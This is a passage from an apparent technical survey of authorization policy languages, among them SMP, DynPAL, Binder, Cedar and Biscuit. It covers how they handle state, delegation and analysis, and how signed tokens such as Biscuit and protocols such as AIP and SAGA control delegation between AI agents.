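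Becker and Nanz observed that programmers usually put such updates in the code that enforces the policy's decisions. An administrator then has to change that code whenever this part of the policy changes, and analysis tools that read only the policy miss the updates. Their language, SMP, lets a rule change the stored facts when the service grants a request. In a Datalog-like notation, the payment service could use this rule, where a plus sign inserts a fact:

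```
pay(A, I) :- agent(A), approved(I), not paid(I), +paid(I).
```

| Request | Stored before the request | Decision | Stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay(helper_7, inv_88)` | no payment | permit | `paid(inv_88)` |
| `pay(helper_7, inv_88)` | `paid(inv_88)` | refuse | `paid(inv_88)` |
| `pay(lead_1, inv_88)` | `paid(inv_88)` | refuse | `paid(inv_88)` |

A minus sign deletes a fact. The service could store `unpaid(inv_88)` when the invoice arrives, require that fact in the rule, and delete it on payment. This version needs no negation, but it isn't monotonic over time either, because each payment removes a permission.

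Becker and Nanz restricted SMP to keep updates predictable. Rules may negate only stored facts, not derived ones. The request must determine exactly which facts change, and updates cannot occur inside recursive rules. Only a granted request can change the stored facts, so SMP cannot count an agent's failed attempts and lock it out after the third.

One of their examples is an online store whose customers may play a film twice after buying it:

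```
buy(X, M)   :- +bought(X, M).
play1(X, M) :- bought(X, M), not played1(X, M), +played1(X, M).
play2(X, M) :- played1(X, M), not played2(X, M), +played2(X, M).
```

SMP has no arithmetic, so each additional viewing requires another rule. Buying the film again also has no effect, because `bought` is already stored. Becker and Nanz's modified version deletes old facts so that a customer can start over, but it shows that even a policy of three rules can be hard to get right once it changes state. Its rules also let a customer buy again after only one viewing. That purchase erases the record of the first viewing but doesn't carry over the unused one, so the customer pays for four viewings and gets three.

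*Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* (Becker, 2009) presented DynPAL, a more expressive successor. Its rules can negate derived facts as long as the policy is stratified. A single update can change many facts, for instance by removing everyone a dismissed agent had appointed, directly or through others. A rule can also call other actions and then check the result. If the check fails, none of the changes take effect.

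### The cost of updates

Updates make policy analysis much harder, because the analyst has to consider every sequence of requests that could change the stored facts.

Becker and Nanz gave an example from health care. Their policy forbids anyone to be active as an administrator and a clinician at the same time. Charlie, an administrator, can nevertheless read Bob's record after this sequence:

1. Charlie activates his administrator role and registers himself as a clinician and Bob as a patient.
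2. Bob activates his patient role.
3. Charlie gives up the administrator role and activates the clinician role.
4. Charlie requests consent to treatment, and Bob gives it.
5. Charlie reads the record.

Each request in the sequence obeys the policy, but the outcome is acceptable only if the hospital meant to let administrators make themselves clinicians. Nobody would notice that question by looking at a single request. Becker and Nanz's algorithm for finding such sequences handled only policies without variables, because variables made the search space grow too fast.

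Becker translated DynPAL policies into planning problems, so that existing AI planning software could search for a sequence of requests leading to a given state. He also showed how hard the search can be when the target is a combination of stored facts:

| Policy and setting | Can any sequence of requests reach the target? |
|---|---|
| Unlimited principals and objects | no algorithm can always decide |
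| A fixed, finite set of principals and objects | EXPSPACE-complete |
| The same, with a fixed policy whose actions have no alternative preconditions | in PSPACE |
| The same, with no negated preconditions and no deletions | polynomial |

In the second row, an algorithm may need exponential memory in the worst case. A rule that allows a payment only once contains either a negated condition or a deletion, so it is not in the polynomial case. But for RT policies without negation, Li and colleagues could check safety in at most cubic time, even with an unlimited number of outsiders.

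When a planner finds no harmful sequence, that result covers only the principals and objects in its input. Becker therefore also used theorem provers, which can show that a property still holds after any possible request, regardless of how many principals take part. A conference could use this method to prove that authors can never review their own papers, no matter how many others they collaborate with.

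### When a missing fact is evidence

A service can safely use negation only if it holds every fact about the negated predicate or can fetch all of them. If rules derive the predicate, the same applies to the facts those rules need. Dung and Thang, whose work Czenko and colleagues cite, similarly proposed that a policy should be monotonic in the credentials a client submits but may be nonmonotonic in what the service knows locally about the client.

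For the payment service, the condition has these consequences:

| Negated condition | Source of the facts | Can the service rely on their absence? |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is not paid | the service's own payment records | yes, if every copy of the service shares them |
| The agent is not blacklisted | certificates that the agent submits | no |
| The agent is not blacklisted | a complete list fetched from the finance office | yes, as of the time the office compiled it |
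| No manager objects | each manager's own records | only if the service knows every manager and all of them reply |

Copies of the service need to share payment records, because two copies with separate records could each find `inv_88` unpaid and pay it. They also have to check and record the payment in one step, or two requests arriving together could both succeed. The finance office can sign the complete blacklist together with the time, so that nobody can remove an entry without invalidating the signature. The service still needs to limit the list's age, since an attacker could otherwise supply an old one. If it cannot get a recent list, it has to refuse the payment, or Helper7 could regain access by blocking the connection to the finance office.

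## Usability, adoption and the successor languages

To write a rule like the blacklist check, an administrator must know which facts the service holds, which ones a requester can withhold, and how the rules combine. Becker and colleagues designed SecPAL believing that poor usability had kept earlier languages from wide use, but their 2006 report cited no survey or user study to support this. In *The Role of Abduction in Declarative Authorization Policies*, Becker and Nanz (2007) instead conjectured that the obstacle was a lack of tools for analyzing policies.

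The evidence that people make mistakes with access rules in general is firmer. Soutei's survey notes cite a 2004 study by Avishai Wool of 37 firewalls, in which one firewall had a single configuration error and the other 36 had more. Attackers could easily have penetrated those 36. Firewall rules have no recursion or delegation, so they should be easier to write than SecPAL policies.

### Attempts to make policies easier to write

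Becker and colleagues gave SecPAL an English-like syntax because few policy authors know formal logic and policies written directly in XML are long and hard to read. The syntax makes a single assertion easy to understand, but the effect of a policy also depends on how its assertions combine. Even SecPAL's designers got this wrong in their examples of nested delegation and separation of duty.

RT0's fixed credential forms gave policy writers fewer choices, but Li and colleagues soon had to extend them. DeTreville proposed ready-made predicates but had not tested the idea.

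The Binder dialect Soutei fixed a more basic problem. Binder follows Prolog in treating capitalized words as variables. An administrator might write this rule to let one user read a file:

```
can(Key, ledger, read) :- pubkey(john, Key).
```

If the administrator capitalizes the name as usual, `John` becomes a variable and the rule gives access to every user with a registered key. Soutei marks variables with a question mark, so `John` and `john` are both constants. According to its documentation, this makes such errors less likely but cannot rule them out.

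Soutei also added a test for whether two values differ. Its compiler accepts the test only if all the values that could be compared are known when evaluation begins. The requester's network address meets this condition, but a value that depends on another principal's statements does not, because some of those statements might be missing after a network failure. The compiler also rejects `?X says may(read)` if nothing supplies a value for `?X`, since the engine would have to search every context it could find. The documentation describes an early prototype with test cases, so it doesn't show how well administrators coped with these rules.

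### Explaining a refusal

A service can show the proof when it grants a request, but when it refuses one, it has only a failed search. *Interactive Access Control for Autonomic Systems* (2008) points out that a client may hold all the necessary credentials without knowing it. Becker and Nanz addressed the problem of explaining refusals with abduction, which works backward from a conclusion to facts that would support it. Given a policy and a refused request, their algorithm computes which missing facts would have led to permission.

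The payment service might have the following rules and facts. The first argument of `named`, `appointed` and `approved` is the principal that signed the statement.

```
agent(A) :- named(finance, A).
agent(H) :- lead(L), appointed(L, H).
can_pay(A, I) :- agent(A), owner(I, O), approved(O, I).

lead(lead_1).
owner(inv_88, dora).
approved(dora, inv_88).
```

Helper7 asks to pay `inv_88` but forgets to submit its appointment. The administrator has declared `named`, `appointed` and `approved` abducible, which means that the algorithm may assume facts with these predicates. It searches for a proof of `can_pay(helper_7, inv_88)` and records its assumptions:

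| Goal | What the algorithm finds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| `agent(helper_7)`, by the first rule | no matching fact | `named(finance, helper_7)` |
| `agent(helper_7)`, by the second rule | `lead(lead_1)` | `appointed(lead_1, helper_7)` |
| `owner(inv_88, O)` | `O` is `dora` | nothing |
| `approved(dora, inv_88)` | a matching fact | nothing |

Either assumption completes the proof, so the service can tell Helper7 that it would have permitted the payment with a certificate from the finance office or an appointment by Lead1. Because the policy is monotonic, adding facts to either answer would also work, but the algorithm discards these larger sets.

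Answers can contain variables. In one of Becker and Nanz's examples, Alice, like Bob in the grid prototype, must delegate access to her file before she knows which machine will run her job. In one answer, Alice delegates access to some `x`, which delegates it to the machine. She replaces `x` with the scheduler's name, and the scheduler later fills in the machine's name. In *Abductive Authorization Credential Gathering*, Becker, Mackay and Dillaway (2009) developed a method that computes the missing credentials without contacting their providers, then collects them in a single pass.

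Administrators can use the same algorithm to look for loopholes. Becker and Nanz tested a policy meant to keep patients from reading their own psychiatric records without professional guidance. The algorithm found two ways around it. The first required someone to classify psychiatric data as nonsensitive, which an administrator could rule out. The second worked for a patient who was also a certified psychiatrist and had consented to treat herself. We know the policy had no other loopholes of this kind because the algorithm finished and its set of answers was complete.

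The algorithm never finishes on some recursive policies. For example, if anyone who can read a file may pass on access, the missing facts could form a delegation chain of any length. Becker and Nanz suggested limiting the number of missing facts, or reporting which predicates are missing but not who must sign them. They also wrote a short program that warns an administrator when a policy might cause this problem.

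Explanations can also reveal confidential parts of a policy, as the parent's request in the Cassandra study showed. A service can filter its answers or exclude certain conditions from abduction, but the requester may then learn too little to fix the problem. Becker and Nanz built a prototype but did not test whether its explanations helped users.

### Languages that came into use

Soutei's 2004 survey notes found no real applications or implementations of Binder. The less expressive KeyNote was already part of the network encryption software in the OpenBSD operating system and of a distributed file system.

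The later policy languages mostly serve applications that hold their own data about users and resources. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them with Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Most of the researchers worked at AWS, so their criticisms of other languages come from a competitor.

Open Policy Agent is an open-source authorization system whose policy language, Rego, is based on Datalog. Rego policies are rules over structured data that the application supplies. Rego uses Datalog-style rules but lacks Binder's `says` and SecPAL's `can say`, so it has no built-in way to delegate decisions to other principals. Each policy author also has to define what "allow" and "deny" mean, which Cutler and colleagues found flexible but potentially confusing for later readers. Rego has no built-in transitive relation either, so Cutler and colleagues'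 policies for nested groups called a library function that searches a graph.

Google's Zanzibar and similar open-source systems, such as OpenFGA, base permissions on stored relationships among users and resources, like who owns a folder and which documents it contains.

### Cedar's permit and forbid policies

AWS released Cedar as open source in May 2023, according to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023). Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. It names a principal, an action and a resource, any of which it can leave open, and may add conditions. In Cedar, the purchasing policy could be:

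```
permit (
  principal in Group::"purchasing_agents",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource
) when {
  resource.amount < 5000 &&
  resource has approvedBy &&
  resource.approvedBy == resource.owner
};

forbid (
  principal in Group::"blacklisted",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource
);
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. If Helper7 is in both groups, the forbid policy overrides the permit policy, and Helper7 cannot pay. If no policy applies, Cedar denies the request. The order of the policies does not matter, because evaluating one policy cannot change the data or affect another policy. In some firewalls, by contrast, changing one rule can alter the effect of every rule after it.

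Errors weaken the protection that forbid policies provide. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy if evaluating it causes an error. Suppose an administrator adds a policy forbidding payment of disputed invoices but misspells the attribute `disputed`. Cedar then skips that policy for every invoice, so agents can pay the disputed ones.

Cedar's validator can catch this mistake before the policy is used. It checks policies against a schema, which lists the types of entities, their attributes and the actions that apply to them. It also requires a policy to check that an optional attribute exists before using it, as the example does with `resource has approvedBy`. But validation is optional, and it cannot detect missing data. If the application fails to record that Helper7 is blacklisted, the forbid policy passes validation but does not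 apply to Helper7.

### What Cedar leaves out

Unlike the ledger program, which defined `above`, a Cedar policy cannot define a new relation for other policies to use. It also cannot contain recursion or general loops. Cedar handles the most common kind of chain through its entity hierarchy, which the application supplies as data. If Helper7 is in a group of helpers and that group is in `purchasing_agents`, then `principal in Group::"purchasing_agents"` is true for Helper7.

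Cedar also has no equivalent of `says`. For Lead1 to appoint Helper7, the company's software could use Cedar to check whether Lead1 may use an `appoint` action and, if so, add Helper7 to the group. Helpers cannot appoint anyone unless a policy permits it. Lead1 can no longer get around the ban by signing a rule, because the service does not evaluate rules from agents. But the payment service now needs access to a shared, current record of every helper, whereas under trust management it could accept a helper it had no record of.

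Cutler and colleagues wanted a language that was expressive, fast, safe and analyzable, and argued that greater expressiveness works against the other three goals. They noted that a small change to a policy in a Datalog-based language can unexpectedly change its running time. No algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs always give the same answers, which would make an analyzer for Rego difficult to build. They considered Cassandra, which has exponential worst-case running time, even harder to analyze. They also found it unclear how Cassandra could support forbid policies, although Becker and Sewell's health records policy let patients hide entries by counting restrictions.

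### Testing the engine against a verified model

Jim protected SD3 against faulty evaluation by checking a proof of every answer. Cedar's developers instead verified a model of the engine and tested the production code against it. They wrote the model in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties:

- A forbid policy that applies always leads to denial.
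- A request that no permit policy covers is denied.
- Every allowed request has a permit policy that covers it.
- The order of policies, and any duplicates, make no difference.
- Evaluating only the policies that Cedar selects as relevant to a request gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error.
- Every Cedar function terminates.

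The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. The production Rust code has 15,693 lines, not counting tests and other supporting code. Each day, automated tests generate millions of policies, data sets and requests and compare the model's answers with those of the Rust code. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, including one that could have kept it running forever. Random testing found 21 more in various components.

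The proofs cover only the model, so an error in the Rust code can go unnoticed if the tests never produce an input that triggers it. SD3's checker would catch a faulty proof of any answer SD3 released. Unlike SD3's checker, Cedar's method can also detect requests that the engine wrongly refuses, and it adds no work when a service decides a request.

### Analysis with a constraint solver

Cedar's symbolic compiler can help an administrator check whether a rewritten policy still permits the same requests. It produces a formula that is true for any request and set of entities on which the two versions give different decisions. The formula goes to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds such a case, the administrator has a concrete counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent.

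Cutler and colleagues illustrate this with a to-do list application. The original policies let all users create lists and view their own, but a forbid policy prevents interns from creating lists. Someone then replaces these with a single permit policy that excludes interns. The solver finds that Aaron, an intern, can no longer view his own lists. Limiting the exclusion to creating lists fixes the mistake.

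The entity hierarchy complicates the encoding. Two different teams can't each be inside the other, but unless the encoding rules this out, the solver may report an impossible counterexample. Rules that exclude cycles for all possible teams would make the problem undecidable, so the compiler adds them only for entities that the policy's expressions refer to. Because Cedar has no recursion, there are finitely many such expressions, and Cutler and colleagues proved that the restricted rules are enough. A solver with enough time and memory can therefore always reach a correct answer.

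Their first proof was on paper. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, presents a framework for building such analyses with a symbolic compiler verified in Lean.

The solver covers every set of entities that fits the schema, so the result remains valid as users and invoices change. It can prove that nobody outside `purchasing_agents` can pay, but it cannot determine who might join that group, because that depends on the application's own code and any policies for appointments. RT's appointments were part of the policy, so Li and colleagues could analyze whether a contractor might bring in Mallory. Cedar's analysis is narrower but faster in practice.

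Checking whether a rewritten policy was equivalent to the original took about 45 to 134 milliseconds, including both encoding and solving. Two of the three policy sets had only five and eight policies, so these times are weak evidence of how long the check would take on sets with hundreds of rules. Such checks have also helped correct policies drafted by language models, as in *AutoCedar* (2026).

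### Comparing performance

Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego on three examples: the to-do application and simplified versions of the permissions in Google Drive and GitHub. For each data size, they generated 200 data sets and ran 500 random requests on each. The table shows how many times faster Cedar was, based on median times averaged over all the data sizes:

| Example | Compared with OpenFGA | Compared with Rego |
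|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| GitHub | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| To-do lists | 35.2 | 42.8 |

In the Google Drive example, increasing the numbers of users, groups, documents and folders from 5 to 50 each raised Cedar's median time from 4 to 5 microseconds, Rego's from 76 to 676, and OpenFGA's from 89 to 219.

The setup probably favored Cedar. OpenFGA's in-memory data store is intended mainly for debugging and is not optimized. The Rego policies searched the group graph for every request, and Cutler and colleagues acknowledged that Rego scales much better if the application computes all indirect memberships beforehand. Cedar's formal model stores each entity together with all its ancestors, and the timings exclude preparing entity data. Cedar's timings may therefore leave out some of the work that Rego's include.

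Even Rego's median of 676 microseconds is less than a thousandth of a second. A delay that short could matter to a service that checks thousands of permissions at once, but would hardly be noticeable before a payment. Cutler and colleagues' results support their claim that Cedar is fast, but speed alone is unlikely to decide which language a typical company chooses.

### Too hard, or not needed

Trust management languages have had limited use, perhaps because they were too hard to work with or because most organizations did not need to delegate decisions to strangers.

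The first explanation fits the errors that are easy to make in Binder and SecPAL. But the evidence consists of examples of possible mistakes, not tests in which administrators wrote policies. The comparison with Cedar does not fill this gap, because Cutler and colleagues described their judgment of Cedar's readability as subjective.

Difficulty alone also cannot explain which tools people adopted. Companies relied on firewalls even though administrators often misconfigured them. Rego became popular even though it is based on Datalog and, in Cutler and colleagues' opinion, can be hard for nonexperts to understand.

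The second explanation fits this history better. Rego, Zanzibar and Cedar differ in syntax and expressive power, but all three normally decide requests from data that one organization or application controls. An administrator can then add a new helper to a shared database, and a signed chain of appointments only adds work. In their study of health records, Becker and Sewell also found delegation less common than they had expected. KeyNote's use in network encryption fits too, because computers that connect over a network may have no shared list of users.

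This evidence is indirect because it shows which languages spread but not why organizations chose them. Availability probably mattered as well, since a company could download KeyNote in 2004 but would have had to build its own Binder engine. AWS also had the staff to maintain Cedar and could use it in its own services, including a gateway for AI agents described in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

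Difficulty and lack of need can also reinforce each other, because an organization that has little use for delegation has little reason to learn a complicated language for it. Cutler and colleagues thought extending Cedar to decentralized policies would be interesting but did not attempt it. Biscuit combines Datalog rules with signed tokens for systems that need to pass on authority without a shared database.

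## Signed tokens for delegation between agents

An application can evaluate a Cedar policy only if it already knows who is making the request and which groups they belong to. This is harder to establish when a user starts an agent, that agent starts others, and the last one calls another organization's service. The service must determine whom the call is for and which rights have been delegated to the calling agent.

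### Acting as the user or for the user

The simplest way to let an agent act for a user is to give it the user's login. ZITADEL, an identity software vendor, explains in its post *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)* that RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. The service receives only the user's identity under impersonation, but receives the agent's as well under delegation.

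Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a demonstration system that gives an agent only the intersection of the user's permissions and its own. In the purchasing company, this would have the following effect when Helper7 works for Dora:

| Action | Dora may | Helper7 may | Impersonating Dora | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier contracts | yes | yes | yes | yes |
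| Approve her invoices | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pay approved invoices | no | yes | no | no |

Impersonation breaks the company's approval rule, because Helper7 could approve an invoice as Dora and then pay it under its own name. The intersection prevents this, but it also stops Helper7 from paying anything for Dora, since she may not make payments herself. DeTreville criticized SPKI for similarly letting an authority grant only rights it held. To allow these payments, the company would have to treat payment as Helper7's own right and require Dora's approval as a separate condition. An intersection works best for tasks the user could have done alone, and even then it can be too broad. If Dora wants a summary of one contract, Helper7 can still read every contract they may both read.

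Red Hat's system records who is acting for whom in JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed sets of attributes. As Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) explains, nested `act` fields make the delegation traceable, much as RTD kept the user's name in every step of a proof. Many outside services do not support these tokens, so a gateway computes the intersection and issues short-lived credentials that they accept. In this design, a server must issue a new token whenever an agent passes on its authority, whereas Biscuit lets the agent narrow the token itself.

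### Biscuit's chain of blocks

Biscuit builds on macaroons, a 2014 design for tokens that any holder can restrict by adding conditions called caveats. A service needs the original secret to verify a macaroon, so any service that can verify macaroons can also forge them. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead. It also replaces caveats with a language based on Datalog with constraints. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes caveats as little more than byte arrays for which each developer had to invent an encoding.

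A Biscuit token starts with an authority block, which contains the issuer's statements. Holders can append further blocks that only add restrictions. If the finance office issues a token to Lead1 and Lead1 narrows it for Helper7, the signatures work as follows:

1. The finance office creates a temporary key pair. With its own secret key, it signs the authority block together with the temporary public key.
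2. It gives Lead1 the signed block and the temporary secret key.
3. Lead1 writes a new block and creates another temporary key pair. It signs the block and the new public key with the secret key it received.
4. Lead1 gives Helper7 both blocks and only the newest secret key.
5. The payment service, which knows the finance office's public key, verifies the authority block. That block's signature covers the public key needed to verify Lead1's block, and so on to the end of the chain.

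Helper7 cannot change Lead1's block without invalidating its signature. It cannot remove the block either, because a token ending with the authority block would need the secret key from step 2, which Lead1 kept. Helper7 therefore cannot drop a restriction and keep the token valid, which solves part of the withholding problem.

A holder can also seal a token by replacing the last secret key with a signature made with that key. Nobody can then append blocks, but the holder can still give the token to someone else. Biscuit is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it, including a thief. Sealing therefore does not enforce the company's ban on further appointments.

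### Facts, checks and policies

The blocks contain Datalog facts and rules, as well as checks, which are conditions that must hold for the token to be valid. For example, `check if time($t), $t < 2026-10-07T18:00:00Z` makes a token expire at 18:00. Variables start with a dollar sign. The service adds facts about the request, such as the time and the amount, and its own policies, which begin with `allow if` or `deny if`.

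According to the Rust library's documentation on Docs.rs, a request succeeds only if every check passes and the first matching policy is an `allow`. If no policy matches, the service refuses the request. The order of policies matters, unlike in Cedar. If an administrator puts `allow if right("pay")` before a policy that denies blacklisted agents, the blacklist has no effect.

Because token holders can add rules, a service may receive one that takes too long to evaluate, just as a Binder service may when it imports a rule with 20 variables from a stranger. Biscuit limits the work of evaluation instead of restricting the form of the rules. Hackage's *Auth.Biscuit*, which documents the Haskell library, gives default limits of 1,000 facts, 100 rounds of evaluation and one millisecond. Evaluation fails if it exceeds a limit, so a slow rule can make authorization fail for the token that contains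 it but cannot tie up the service for long.

Tokens are small enough to send with every request. In the Rust documentation's example, a token that grants four rights over files takes 249 bytes, and appending one check increases it to 385.

### A limit that shrinks at each hop

Suppose the company now lets helpers start other helpers. The finance office issues a token to Lead1, which passes a narrower one to Helper7, which passes a still narrower one to Helper8. Helper8's token contains three blocks:

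```
// Authority block, signed by the finance office
right("pay");
check if amount($a), $a < 5000;

// Block added by Lead1
check if amount($a), $a < 4000;
check if time($t), $t < 2026-10-07T18:00:00Z;

// Block added by Helper7
check if amount($a), $a < 3500;
```

When Helper8 asks to pay invoice `inv_88`, the payment service adds facts from the request and its own records:

```
invoice("inv_88");
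amount(3200);
time(2026-10-07T15:00:00Z);
approved("inv_88");
allow if right("pay"), invoice($i), approved($i);
```

All four checks pass and the policy matches, so the service pays. The table shows which payments each agent could make at that time, assuming that the owners have approved the invoices:

| Agent and amount | Below 5,000 | Below 4,000 | Below 3,500 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
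| Lead1, 4,500 | pass | not in its token | not in its token | permit |
| Helper7, 3,800 | pass | pass | not in its token | permit |
| Helper8, 3,800 | pass | pass | fail | refuse |
| Helper8, 3,200 | pass | pass | pass | permit |

If Helper8 appended a check for amounts below 10,000, the earlier checks would still apply, so the token would permit the same payments as before. Lead1 and Helper7 can each narrow the token without contacting the finance office, and the payment service doesn't need a list of helpers.

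The limits apply to each payment separately. Helper8 could pay three invoices of 3,200 each, for a total of 9,600, and every payment would pass. Lead1 could also give the same limit to ten helpers. *AIP*, a 2026 protocol described below, puts a budget into such tokens. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that this budget is also a ceiling for each token, not a running balance. Agents can copy and narrow a token offline, and it cannot record what happened to the other copies, so enforcing a total requires some component to track spending across all the agents.

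The chain shows the service who issued the right and how holders narrowed it, but not which agents it passed through. The finance office can name Lead1 in the authority block, but the later blocks are signed with temporary keys, so anyone with the token could have added them.

### Keeping later blocks from forging facts

A check passes if some combination of facts satisfies it. If all the blocks shared one set of facts, Helper8 could append `amount(100)` to its token and then request a payment of 3,800. The service would then have two amount facts, and `amount(100)` would satisfy every limit.

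Biscuit prevents this by restricting which facts each part of the program can use:

| Rules, checks and policies in | Facts available by default |
|---|---|
| Authority block | authority block, service |
| Appended block | the same block, authority block, service |
| Service | authority block, service |

Helper8's `amount(100)` is visible only inside Helper8's block, so it could satisfy only checks that Helper8 wrote. Similarly, if Helper8 appends `right("refund")`, the service's policies cannot use it. The Rust documentation describes a looser rule that lets a block also use facts from earlier blocks, but a later block still cannot influence an earlier one. In current versions, a policy author can request wider access with `trusting previous`. Hackage's *Auth.Biscuit.Token* warns that a query with this annotation covers facts from all blocks, including untrusted ones.

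In Binder, Helper8's claim would become `helper_8 says amount(100)` and have no effect unless a rule accepted Helper8's claims about amounts. Binder thus labels an outsider's facts with their source, while Biscuit hides facts in ordinary blocks from the service's rules. Both methods stop an outsider's fact from passing as the service's own. But hidden facts also cannot support a request, so a token holder could not use an ordinary block to prove that Dora approved an invoice.

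Third-party blocks, which prompted a new version of the specification according to clementd (2023), in *Biscuit 3.0*, fill this gap. They carry an additional signature from a named key, and a check or policy can choose to accept facts from that key:

```
check if approved("inv_88") trusting {dora_key};
```

Helper8 sends Dora some technical information about its token, and she returns a signed block containing `approved("inv_88")`. She cannot use the token because she never receives it. Her approval now counts even though she has no right to pay, which a simple intersection of rights could not express.

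This comes close to Binder's `dora says approved(inv_88)`, but a Binder rule can put a variable before `says` and look up the invoice's owner itself. In Biscuit, the application must find the right key and substitute it for `{dora_key}`. The protection also depends on the library handling keys correctly. The Hackage *Changelog for biscuit-haskell* records a security fix to how the Haskell version stored the public keys of third-party blocks.

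In Binder, Lead1 could sign a rule that adopts all of Helper7's appointments. The same rule would do nothing in an ordinary Biscuit block, because its conclusions would stay in that block. But Lead1 does not need the rule in Biscuit, because holders can pass on tokens by default. A company that wants to limit delegation depth therefore has to add a mechanism for it.

### Tokens in agent protocols

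Biscuit defines a token, but not how agents find each other's keys or attach tokens to their messages. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and exchange tasks through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which required authentication. MCP has since gained optional support for OAuth, the most common standard for granting applications access to a user's account.

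*AIP* carries Biscuit tokens through MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. The authority block names the person or system that started the chain and sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum delegation depth. Each agent that delegates appends a block signed with its own key. This block names both agents, narrows the rights and describes the purpose. The last agent may add a completion block with the cost and a hash of the result. Together, these blocks record the agents involved, which a plain Biscuit token does not do. For a single hop, *AIP* uses a simpler JWT.

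Permanent agents publish their public keys at a web address under their organization's domain. A temporary helper can use its public key as its name, so a lead agent can start one without registering it anywhere.

Prakash reports the following measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifying a single-hop token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Size of each delegation block | 340 to 380 bytes |
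| Verifying a token with five delegations | under 1 ms |
| Added time for an MCP call over HTTP | 0.22 ms |
| Added time in a multi-agent task with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms, or 0.086% of the total |

The implementation also rejected all 600 attacks in a test covering six categories of attack. Only the chained tokens caught the attacks in two categories: exceeding the maximum depth and leaving the purpose blank to evade an audit. Given the timings, speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The attack results are weaker evidence because Prakash designed both the protocol and the tests.

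Exchanging OAuth tokens can leave a record of the delegation chain, as Red Hat's nested `act` fields show, although Prakash also argues that it leaves none. The stronger argument for Biscuit is that an agent can narrow its token without asking a server. *AIP* describes this narrowing as cryptographically enforced, but *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a competing protocol, observes that a verifier has to run a Datalog engine to reject a token that breaks the rules. The signatures show that nobody altered the blocks, but an engine with a bug could still accept a block that widens a right. *InterSAGE* also claims that *AIP* misses cases in which an operator widens its agent's capabilities, because *AIP* assumes a single issuer.

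These proposals come mainly from research papers with prototypes. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* also suggested tokens based on macaroons, but according to Prakash it included no implementation. Biscuit is a more established open-source project. The Eclipse Foundation hosts its specification, a reference library in Rust and versions for several other languages, and lists a major release in June 2025. Smaller projects and individual developers also recommend it for agents. Daniel Vaughan's personal blog post *Biscuit Tokens for Agent Identity* (2026) proposes that a parent agent use Biscuit tokens to give each sub-agent fewer tools, a lower budget and a shorter lifetime. None of this shows that large organizations use Biscuit to control agents.

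### Contact between agents under user control

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the earlier step of deciding whether one agent may contact another. A central service called the Provider keeps a registry of users and their agents. Users write a contact policy for each of their agents, with patterns specifying which agents may contact it and a budget of one-time keys for each. SAGA does not use Datalog or Biscuit.

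For example, Alice's calendar agent might match a rule for itself with a budget of 15, a rule for all calendar agents at her company with 10, and a rule for all the company's agents with 25. The most specific rule wins, so it gets 15 keys. It then contacts another agent, B, in four steps:

1. Alice's agent asks the Provider for access to B. The Provider checks B's contact policy, deducts one key from the budget and returns the key with B's address.
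2. Both agents use this key and Alice's agent's long-term key to compute a shared secret.
3. B issues an access token encrypted with that secret. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the public key of Alice's agent.
4. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request. When the token expires or reaches its limit, the agent needs another one-time key.

With 15 keys and ten requests per token, Alice's agent can send B at most 150 requests before B's user has to renew the budget. A user can also block an agent or deactivate their own, which Biscuit's offline design does not allow without a separate revocation service. However, SAGA's agents depend on the Provider to enforce the policies, and the Provider must be online whenever they need a new key.

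Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks on SAGA, which rejected seven, including stolen tokens, expired tokens and attempts by agents to register copies of themselves. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, so SAGA accepted its requests until the token ran out. If an agent shares its keys with an accomplice, SAGA also cannot tell the two apart.

The overhead depends on how often an agent has to contact the Provider. Each renewal takes one round trip plus about 7 ms of cryptographic work. If the round trip takes 150 ms, 100 requests with a limit of ten per token add 10 × 157 = 1,570 ms, or 15.7 ms per request. A limit of 50 reduces this to 3.1 ms but gives a compromised agent five times as many requests before it must renew. In three tasks with the agents and the Provider on different continents, the model took most of the time:

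| Task | Model | Model time | Network time | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 s | 0.79 s | 0.165 s |
| Filing expenses from emails | GPT-4.1 | 26.9 s | 1.32 s | 0.165 s |
| Writing a blog post | Qwen-2.5 | 363.6 s | 1.32 s | 0.165 s |

SAGA added less than 0.6% to the running time of even the quickest task. It does not decide what an agent may do after making contact, so the payment service would still need its own policy for payments.

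### Approvals that expire before the payment

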